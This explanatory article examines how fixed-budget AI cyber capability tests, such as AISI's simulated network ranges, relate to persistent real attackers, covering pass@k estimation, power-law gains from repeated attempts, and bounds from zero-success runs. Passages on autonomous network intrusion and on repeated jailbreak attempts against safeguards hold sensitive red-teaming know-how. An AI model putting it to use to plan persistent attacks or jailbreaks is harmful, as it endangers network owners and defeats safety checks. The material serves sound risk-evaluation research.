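# Attempt budgets and attacker persistence: what fixed-budget AI capability tests say about real attacks

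## What a fixed-budget test measures and what an attacker does

In an AI capability test, testers give a model tasks whose outcomes they can check and count its successes. Some tests cover dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks, and developers and governments use the scores to judge how much risk a model brings. These tests normally stop the model after a fixed amount of work. Real attackers can return the next day, spend more, discard what failed and change their method, but they can also get caught, which cannot happen in most tests. Research on these differences comes mainly from cybersecurity, where success is easy to check and testing is most advanced.

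### A test and its vocabulary

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network, or cyber range, that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test advanced models. It runs in a sandbox, a set of machines cut off from the outside world. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On each turn, the model issues a command, and a surrounding program (the scaffold) carries it out and returns the result. The attempt ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

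According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 tries. On a second range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, it succeeded in 3 of 10.

An attempt is one complete try at a goal, ending in success or failure. A run is one attempt by a model in a test. For example, AISI made ten runs on each range. The budget is the limit on a run or a set of runs, counted in tokens, turns, time, money or number of runs. The checker is whatever reveals that an output works. A campaign is all of one attacker's attempts at one goal, and persistence is how many attempts the attacker makes on a target, or how much effort they put in, before giving up.

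Two scores recur in this field. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single run succeeds: 60% for The Last Ones and 30% for Cooling Tower. The other, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, estimate it for each task from n runs, of which c succeeded:

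$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain no success. For Cooling Tower, with ten runs and three successes, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The same ten runs can therefore be reported as 30% or 92%, and reports mix the two kinds of figure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security firm's evaluation of an OpenAI model, gives an average success rate of 59% for one suite, but for another it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once".

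A single run can also include several tries. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run, and in one condition told the model after each answer whether it was correct. A pass@1 score from that condition already includes a good deal of retrying with a checker's help, so it doesn't mean the same thing as a pass@1 score from a test that accepts only one answer.

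### What a single capped run leaves out

Wei and colleagues describe a hacking agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model acts, reads the result and adds it to its memory until it solves the task or runs out of turns. The outer loop clears the memory and restarts the inner loop, up to k times. A single capped run is one pass through the outer loop. An attacker can do at least three things that such a run leaves out.

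An attacker can retry, but tests allow only a limited number of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 3 attempts (k = 3) for Cybench, a widely used set of 40 hacking challenges; 10 for the UK and US institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1; and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attacker with weeks to spare and an automated agent could make well over 30 attempts.

An attacker can also choose among outputs. Suppose a model writes twenty versions of an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The attacker can test all twenty on a private copy of the vulnerable software and use only the one that works. The nineteen failures would lower an average score, but the victim never sees them.

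An attacker can also learn between attempts. The standard protocol wipes the model's memory before each run, which keeps runs independent and makes the pass@k formula valid. A real attacker has no reason to do this. Wei and colleagues had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed run, with no outside help, and this worked better than plain repetition. Once each run depends on earlier failures, the formula no longer applies. Attackers can go further before the campaign starts by retraining the model on its own successes or redesigning the scaffold around it.

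### Why testers cap the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives two reasons for caps: they keep tests affordable and they keep them comparable.

A single run is inexpensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. The total is higher because a usable score needs many tasks and several runs of each. In one comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model 70 tasks with five attempts per task. At $10 a run, that would cost $3,500 per model, still not a large sum for a government institute. Time may well be the tighter limit. On Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve such runs in sequence would take about three weeks, and testers do not always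 have that long. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a single access point to the model and quickly hit its usage limits before the release date.

A token cap known to be too low can still be justified if it makes models comparable. AISI tracks progress through time horizons, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes with a given reliability. For these measurements, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, and says that this understates what they can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the cap, and solved the sixth every time without it.

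Tight caps make scores reproducible but sometimes odd. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) allowed one attempt of five steps on each of 171 pieces of the Cybench challenges, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of them. Anthropic had reported a pass@1 of 93% on Cybench for the older Opus 4.6, a figure that *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites as a sign that the benchmark is nearly exhausted. The tasks differ somewhat, since one version splits up the challenges, but the newer model seems very unlikely to be three times worse, so most of the gap is probably due to the test protocol.

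A budget cap does not distort a risk estimate if a larger budget would not have changed the result. AISI found that this was roughly true for older models, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from errors, and extra tokens mostly added cost. Since about November 2025, it has no longer been true for the strongest models on cyber tasks.

### The argument that capped scores understate risk

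The argument rests on four premises.

1. Attackers can spend more than the test did. Wei and colleagues point to the money at stake: ransomware alone moves over a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers, against a few dollars for a typical test run. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, asks for preparedness frameworks, the rules by which developers decide when a model counts as dangerous, to allow for realistic high-compute use. How much any particular attacker will spend is a question about people and cannot come from the test.

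2. Success keeps rising beyond the test's budget. If the curve of success against effort is still climbing where the test stops, the score is a lower bound, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts it. McFadyen and colleagues found it still climbing at 50 million tokens for all ten models they examined on short hacking tasks. It does not climb everywhere. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. Even in hacking, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking and defending agents, reports that lifting a cap of $0.80 per run gained GPT-5.5 only 2.6 percentage points on Cybench, since most of the challenges it solves cost less than that anyway.

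3. The attacker can recognise a success. Breaking in usually announces itself: the encrypted text becomes readable, or the intruder gains privileges that were out of reach a moment before. Wei and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of the field. McFadyen and colleagues are more careful about where it applies. They consider a perfect correctness signal realistic where something outside the model can do the checking, such as running code or a formal proof, and less so for open-ended expert questions.

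4. Failed attempts are cheap and leave the way open. Here Wei and colleagues draw the distinction that matters most for the rest of the subject. In a non-stateful environment the attacker can restore the starting point, or has many identical copies. Searching a downloaded program for flaws is like this, and so is guessing passwords against a stolen file of scrambled ones. A stateful environment remembers. A login page locks the account after several failures, or a firewall blocks the address from which a suspicious query came. For stateful targets Wei and colleagues set k = 1.

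The conclusion depends on all four conditions holding together, at least where the attacker's advantage comes from repetition. An attacker with a vast budget but no checker collects many outputs and can't tell which of them works, if any. An attacker with a perfect checker, but a target that shuts after the first failure, succeeds only at the pass@1 rate. Longer attempts are a partial exception, because an attacker can use extra tokens on one careful try without retrying. Against a live network, though, a longer try may also give defenders more time to notice it.

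### The argument that they overstate it

The opposite argument is that the test environment makes attacks easier than they are in reality. Nobody is watching a sandbox, and it resets perfectly, so a clumsy first run leaves no trace that could spoil the second. In AISI's earlier cyber tests, the models even learned for certain whether they had completed the task, which a real victim wouldn't confirm. AISI also describes several of its ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has initial access. On this view, a larger budget would make the error worse, because it adds more attempts that a real defender would have cut short. An event that cuts attempts short, whether detection, a ban or a patched flaw, is called closure.

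The best experimental support comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who sent an AI attacker into the same networks with and without AI defenders that could harden machines, watch for intruders and respond. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when nobody defended and none against the best defensive setup. In a military-style exercise, it went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. On a business network, the defended attacker moved three times more slowly and took 45% fewer machines, but it still got in. When a smaller model defended that network, 11 of 13 machines fell, as many as with no defender. The smaller model spotted the intruder sooner, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out.

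These effects are large, but they come from only a few networks and from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Each session on the 6- and 30-machine networks lasted 60 minutes, so the defences were also tested on a fixed budget. The results don't show whether a defence that holds for an hour would hold against an attacker who returns every night for a month.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk depends on how often attackers use an ability and how much damage follows, and that a capability score captures only part of what determines how often they use it. Their example is phishing, fraudulent email meant to extract passwords or money. Language models wrote such emails well from late 2022, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, perhaps because writing the email was never the hard part. That evidence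 is old and concerns chatbots, not agents that work alone for days, so it is a poor guide to current use. But the reasoning still applies. If the bottleneck in an attack lies outside the tested task, a higher score on that task changes the risk little.

### One result, read both ways

The two arguments can draw on the same runs, as they can with Zero Energy. The model's goal was to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in a company's research network, starting without any login. AISI planted no route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 completed runs.

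AISI regards the result as a lower bound. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it has published, and AISI adds that bigger budgets, a better scaffold or a human guide could improve the results. But the test also made the attack easier in several ways, which Help Net Security lists. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to access.

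None of these allowances affects whether the models would do better with more tokens, and giving them more tokens would not show how they fare against a security team. The argument that the test understates the models' ability depends on the attacker's budget, the slope of the success curve where the test stops, the quality of the checker and whether the target resets. The opposing argument depends on the chance that each attempt triggers a closure, the speed of the response, and the share of real targets where anyone is watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has offered a judgement on that share, but no number. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of British company networks as they are commonly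 run.

The four premises can also hold for one part of a campaign but not another. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who first study a target, build a copy of it and improve their agent on the copy, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. They then make one attempt on the real system. The rehearsal meets all four premises, but the attackers may get no second chance at the real system.

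## How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker with a private copy of a target can repeat an attempt as often as the computing budget allows. How much that helps depends on the per-attempt success probability, p, and on how much p varies between tasks (heterogeneity). An average score hides this variation, so two tests with the same score can imply very different chances of success for a persistent attacker.

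### One task with a fixed chance

Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Each further attempt reduces the chance that every attempt fails by the same factor, a pattern called exponential decay. Halving that chance therefore always takes the same number of extra attempts, about 7 when each attempt has a 10% chance of success and 69 when it has a 1% chance.

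The formula also gives the number of attempts needed for a chance s of success, which is log(1 − s) / log(1 − p), rounded up. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to check systems for flaws, calculates that a 95% chance takes 29 attempts at p = 10% and 149 at p = 2%. When p is small, the number needed for a 95% chance is close to 3 divided by p.

Within a single benchmark, p can vary much more than that. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 2 attempts on the easiest problem, 17 on the middle one and 598 on the hardest.

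### From one task to a whole test

The score pass@k averages the one-task formula over all tasks in a test:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

E is the average over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that an attacker solves a randomly chosen test task within k attempts.

Testers cannot observe p directly and see only c successes in n runs. Chen and colleagues, who took the pass@k score from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues, showed that substituting c/n for p in the formula gives the wrong answer on average. They introduced the estimator given earlier, which is now standard.

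Their estimator is right on average because any particular selection of k runs has probability (1 − p)^k of containing no success. The share of selections with no success, which the estimator subtracts from 1, therefore also averages (1 − p)^k over many repetitions of the test.

For a task with p = 50%, the true pass@2 is 75%. If the task is run twice, there is a 25% chance that both runs fail, a 50% chance that exactly one succeeds, and a 25% chance that both succeed. The shortcut of putting c/n into the formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%. For AISI's Cooling Tower range, the shortcut would put pass@5 at 83% instead of 92%.

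The estimator works only for k up to n, because it depends on choosing k runs from the n available. When k exceeds n, no estimator can be right on average for every value of p, because (1 − p)^k is a polynomial of degree k in p, while the expected value of anything computed from the successes in n runs is a polynomial of degree at most n. Estimates for k above n require an assumption about how p is distributed across tasks.

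Pass@k can be estimated when k is close to n, but the estimate is poor. Cooling Tower had seven failures, so every selection of eight runs contains a success and the estimated pass@8 is 100%. If p were 30%, the true pass@8 would be 94%. At k = n, a task scores 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the metric, says the estimator requires independent runs and an n that is reasonably large compared with k. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem and went no higher than k = 100.

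### Three tests with the same score

Suppose three tests all have a pass@1 of 1%. In the even test, every task has p = 1%. In the all-or-nothing test, the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. The mixed test lies in between, and its p varies across tasks according to a Beta distribution.

A Beta distribution describes a spread of values between 0 and 1 using two positive numbers. The distribution's average is the first number divided by the sum of the two. If both numbers are large, the values bunch around the average, and if the first is well below 1, many values are close to zero. The mixed test uses Beta(0.1, 9.9), which averages 0.1/10, or 1%. Half of the test's tasks have a p below about 1 in 16,000, while about 2% have a p above 10%.

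For the even test, where each attempt at any task has a 1% chance of success, pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For the all-or-nothing test it stays at 1%, because 1% of the tasks are solved on every attempt and the rest are never solved.

The mixed test takes a little more work. When an attempt fails, the task was probably one of the harder ones, so the outlook for the next attempt gets worse. For this Beta distribution, the average chance of success after i failures is 0.1/(10 + i). It is 1% on the first attempt, 0.5% after ten failures and 0.09% after 99. The chance that all hundred attempts fail is the product of the separate chances of failure:

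$$\frac{9.9}{10}\times\frac{10.9}{11}\times\frac{11.9}{12}\times\cdots\times\frac{108.9}{109}\approx 0.78$$

So pass@100 is about 22%. The gap between the tests keeps widening as attempts increase:

| Attempts per task | Even test | Mixed test | All-or-nothing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 1% |

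The even and all-or-nothing tests are the two extremes. For a given average, any spread in p lowers the curve, because reducing p on hard tasks loses more successes than raising it on easy tasks gains. If half the tasks had p = 2% and the other half p = 0, pass@100 would be 43% instead of 63%. A pass@1 of 1% is thus compatible with any pass@100 between 1% and 63%. Putting an average score into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the highest pass@k consistent with that average, which can be far above the actual figure.

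Assuming that every task has the same chance of being solved can greatly overstate the gain from repeated attempts. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks. Tmax-9B, a small model, solved 55.1% of the tasks on an average attempt (pass@1). If every task had that same chance of being solved, five attempts would have solved 98% of them, but 32 attempts solved only 84%. The larger GLM-5.2 went from 72.8% on an average attempt to 92.0% after 32, leaving 8% of the tasks unsolved.

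### Curves from thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic curves of success over very large numbers of attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had models write 10,000 independent answers to each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems. For a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, made up of real bug reports from software projects, they made 250 attempts per report. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

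Very weak models gained the most in relative terms. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B rose more than 300-fold, from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If each attempt had a 0.02% chance of success on every problem, the result would have been about 86%. The tiny Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems, where equally difficult problems would have given practically 100%. These models are long outdated, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

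Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted most of the curves:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

The positive constants a and b depend on the model and the test. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, so the failure rate follows a power law, falling as a power of the number of attempts. The formula did not fit every case, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departed from it on a set of formal mathematical proofs.

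They also noticed that models of the same family had success-rate curves of similar shape, shifted sideways when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic scale. In those families, a worse model needed roughly a fixed multiple of a better model's attempts to match its success rate.

### Why the average follows a power law

The curves were puzzling because failure on any single task should fall exponentially with repeated attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the tasks individually. They used the Pythia models' answers to 128 MATH problems and a separate set of attempts to jailbreak leading models, which means getting them to comply with requests that their safeguards should block. Failure did fall exponentially on each problem and on each of 159 harmful requests, and the slower decline appeared only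 when results were averaged across tasks.

After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all tasks whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and almost none whose p is well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. In the mixed test, 52% of tasks have p below 1 in 10,000, and the failure rate after 10,000 attempts is 50%. As k grows, 1/k approaches zero, and the failure rate falls only as fast as the share of nearly impossible tasks below that threshold shrinks.

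To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of tasks at each value of p, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C p^(b − 1), with C and b positive. For large k only small values of p matter, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Then

$$1-\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\, C p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The last step substitutes u = kp, which moves the factor k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves Γ(b), a constant that depends only on b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the average follows a power law with exponent b for large k.

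If nearly impossible tasks are rare enough, the average failure rate does not follow a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that when the density of per-attempt success rates across tasks vanishes fast enough near zero, the average failure rate falls faster than any power of k, the number of attempts. One model in the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B, showed this faster decline. Every harmful request got through within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

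Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had derived a power law a few months earlier by assuming a Beta distribution, for which b is the first of the two parameters. Levi's fits to the curves of Brown and colleagues correspond to a first parameter of about 0.35 and a second between 2 and 20, so most problems were hard for the models and a minority were easy. Levi also includes a separate factor for the largest share of tasks that a model could ever solve.

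Both theories assume independent attempts and a checker that recognises every success. A checker that makes errors changes the results, because an attacker can only use a success that the checker finds. In a finite test, the power law also holds only over a limited range of attempts, though that range is sometimes very long. If all 128 problems have some p above zero, one of them is the hardest, and once only that one is left, the failure rate falls exponentially again.

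Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the density near zero has this form because benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks with a spread of difficulty and because researchers pay more attention to tidy curves. Neither reason applies to real targets. Company networks were not selected to give a language model a balanced range of challenges, so an exponent measured on a benchmark should not be applied to them without separate evidence.

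### The price of halving the failure rate

If the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b, halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as many total attempts. The attacker has to double the total when b = 1 and quadruple it when b = 0.5. At Levi's typical value of 0.35, each halving multiplies the total by about seven.

In the mixed test, b is 0.1, so halving the failure rate takes 1,024 times as many attempts. The rate falls to about 50% after 10,000 attempts and to 25% after about 10 million. In the even test, 69 more attempts halve the failure rate, no matter how many have already been made.

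A low exponent also affects how an attacker should divide attempts between targets. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, point out that when b is below 1, which they describe as the common case, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite. A few tasks take so many attempts that they dominate the average. Someone who works on each task until it is solved will eventually get stuck on one of these.

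The better policy is to try each task once, set aside those that fail, and return to them only after trying all the others. Meir and colleagues proved that, for independent attempts, no other fixed interval for switching between tasks does better, whatever the distribution of p. In the mixed test, for example, an attempt on a fresh task has a 1% chance of success, compared with 0.1% for a task that has withstood 90 attempts. Switching targets therefore lets an attacker who will take any victim avoid most of the slowdown from the power law. That option isn't available to an attacker who needs one particular network, and a long series of failures suggests that the network's p is low.

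### Do attempts by one model fail together?

All this assumes that attempts are independent, which seems doubtful. A model that has never learned a technique will still lack it on the hundredth attempt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the effect using questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. By the usual statistical measure, thirty answers from one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers.

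The formula can still hold when attempts share blind spots, because p already includes them. If a task falls in a model's blind spot, every attempt at it has a low p. Once p is fixed, one failed attempt does not change the next attempt's chance of success. The attempts look correlated only when results from easy and hard tasks are pooled. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the same distinction, noting that attempts that share a model and a prompt can still be independent of each other given that prompt.

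The shape of the pass@k curve isn't enough to determine whether attempts at the same task also depend on one another. Levi also tried a model without differences in difficulty, in which attempts at a task are correlated and each new one counts for less than the one before. This model also fitted the curves of Brown and colleagues well. Distinguishing this explanation from differences in difficulty requires looking at the results task by task.

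Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, used two sets of published logs to examine why repeated attempts are correlated. One set contained five separate sessions in which a small Llama model answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. If something besides difficulty made attempts within a session correlated, the success rate on a given problem would vary between sessions. It barely did, and the correlation within a problem was about 0.0007. Differences in difficulty produced a correlation of about 0.4 in the same logs, and between 0.41 and 0.61 in those of Brown and colleagues. At least for this kind of task, differences in difficulty account for nearly all the correlation.

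Bay and Yearick also worked out how correlation slows the growth of success. Let s be the average score for one attempt, and ρ the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen task:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{s(1-s)}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \le 1-(1-s)^k$$

For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if the correlation ρ is zero, and a wider spread of p around the same average can only lower the curve. In the examples above, ρ is 0 for the even test, 1/11 for the mixed test and 1 for the all-or-nothing test. If p follows a Beta distribution, the exponent of the power law is s(1 − ρ)/ρ, so for a given score, each further halving of the failure probability takes more attempts when ρ is higher.

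Real data follow this only roughly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had s = 27% and ρ = 0.48 on the MATH problems, which gives an exponent of about 0.29. A Beta distribution with these values gives a pass@10,000 of about 94%, but the measured value was 98%.

Survey statisticians use an "effective" sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), to measure how precisely a sample estimates an average score when its members resemble each other. This number should not replace the number of attempts in the one-task formula, because it doesn't measure the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and it was about two for the 10,000 answers per problem in the logs of Brown and colleagues. Yet on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 10,000 answers included a correct one for all, or very nearly all, of the problems that Bay and Yearick counted.

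*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows this with two hypothetical tests, both with an average p of 10% and a correlation of 0.1. In the first, p follows Beta(0.9, 8.1), and the success curve eventually approaches 100%. In the second, p is 19% for about 53% of the tasks and zero for the rest, so the curve levels off at about 53%. The effective-number shortcut wrongly predicts a ceiling of 65% for both.

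To measure an average score, Bay and Yearick recommend about two runs per problem and as many problems as possible. But a test designed that way provides almost no information about what a hundred attempts at one task would achieve.

Their evidence on independence comes from a small model answering mathematics problems. On a stateful target, such as a live network, one failure can make the next attempt harder. A more general formula covers such cases. Let h₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on:

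$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-h_i)$$

This holds whether or not the attempts are independent. h can rise if the attacker learns from failures, or fall if the defender reacts. Suppose h starts at 10% and each failed attempt alerts the defender enough to halve it. Then the total chance of success never exceeds 19%, however many attempts the attacker makes. If h stayed at 10%, the total would pass 95% at the 29th attempt.

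### Tasks that no number of attempts will solve

If p is exactly zero for some tasks, the success curve levels off at 1 minus the share of those tasks. Brown and colleagues may have found a case where p is zero for every problem. All eight Pythia models they tried on CodeContests failed every problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because the models' training included little code. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed only one GSM8K problem in all 10,000 attempts, and that apparent zero came from an error in the answer key.

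A few failed runs are weak evidence that p is zero. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a study of models that write small programs, found groups of tasks with no success in three to five tries. In a larger test on the same kinds of task, the model solved 5% to 38% of them. Even at p = 38%, all five attempts fail about 9% of the time.

More runs narrow the range of plausible values for p, the chance that a single run succeeds, but they can't show that p is 0. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that for any number of runs, there is a positive p so small that the results would look practically the same as with p = 0. If p is 1 in 100,000, for example, a thousand runs have only about a 1% chance of producing any successes. Testers can report that a model did not succeed within a certain number of attempts, but to say that it never would, they need some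 other reason, such as knowing that the task is impossible.

A score of zero also applies only to the model and settings tested. In the tests by Suvarna and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at one task, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32. An attacker who can switch models is stopped only by tasks that all of those models fail. Settings matter even when the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found that the best value for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. More random answers are worse on average but more varied, and only one of the hundred has to work. A test tuned for the best pass@1 can therefore understate how likely the same model is to succeed over many attempts.

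Whether a tiny p matters in practice depends on how persistent the attacker is. A p of 1 in 100,000 gives a 0.1% chance of success over 100 attempts, which most defenders could ignore, but a chance of more than 99.9% over a million attempts on an offline copy.

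## What a few test runs can say about many attempts

Some attackers could make a million attempts on an offline copy, but testers seldom make more than a few dozen runs per task. Any estimate for a more persistent attacker therefore relies on an assumption as well as the test runs, and the assumption matters more the further the attacker's attempts exceed the number of runs. The simplest case is a task that the model never solved.

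### No successes on one task

A row of failures does not show that p is zero, but it does limit how large p can plausibly be. Statisticians usually report the largest p that would still give such a record a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This upper limit is 26% after 10 failed runs and 3% after 100. For more than about 30 runs, it is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed, and warn doctors not to conclude from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

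For a persistent attacker, the chance of at least one success in k further attempts matters more than p. Its upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(k/n):

| Failed runs | Bound for 10 further attempts | Bound for 100 | Bound for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The bound is 95% whenever k equals n. At this confidence level, testers who have seen only failures cannot rule out a 95% chance of at least one success in the same number of further attempts. To show that an attacker's chance is at most 5%, they need about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker will make, or 5,841 failed runs for 100 attempts.

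A short test in which the model never succeeds reveals very little about a persistent attacker, but a few successes can make the test nearly conclusive. AISI's three successes in ten runs on Cooling Tower imply, at the same confidence, that p is at least 8.7%. If attempts are independent and the target resets, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then at least 99%. Even a single success in ten runs would put p above 0.5%, which is enough for a 99% chance of success within 1,000 attempts.

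Developers count zero-success results in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several published results. An OpenAI figure comes from repeated runs on one task. An Anthropic figure counts challenges, with 30 attempts allowed at each. A report on Google's Gemini counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. For a single unsolved challenge, the 95% upper bound on p is 45% after 5 failures and 9.5% after 30. A reported "0%" supports no bound unless the number of runs is also given.

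A test can also record zero successes across many tasks with one run each. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, its average rate of harmful answers is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. But as with the even and all-or-nothing tests, the average does not show how much an attacker would gain by repeating requests.

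Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. If the tester is trying to tell a true rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, seeing no harmful answers in 520 requests shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and a model with the 0.1% rate would produce no harmful answers 59% of the time. These low rates matter when an attacker can make thousands of attempts.

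Adding requests is a slow way to gather evidence, and Kaur points out that a better method of drawing out the behaviour can provide more evidence than a larger test. If a method would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failure with it is as informative as roughly 4,400 requests in the low-rate example that all fail to produce the behaviour. These percentages are invented for illustration, and testers rarely know such figures for their own methods.

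### From an upper bound to a forecast

The upper bound describes a bad case that the data do not exclude. To forecast what will probably happen, testers also need a prior, a distribution for p that expresses what they believed before the runs. Beta distributions are convenient here, because n failures simply turn a Beta(a, b) prior into Beta(a, b + n). The chance of at least one success in k further attempts is then

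$$1-\frac{B(a,\;b+n+k)}{B(a,\;b+n)}$$

where B is the beta function, a standard function available in most statistical software.

With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of p is equally likely beforehand, and the formula simplifies to k/(n + k + 1). After ten failures, the chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts is 100/111, or about 90%. With the same ten failures, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, gives about 70%. A tester who knew that the task came from the mixed test described earlier, with its Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, would get 17%.

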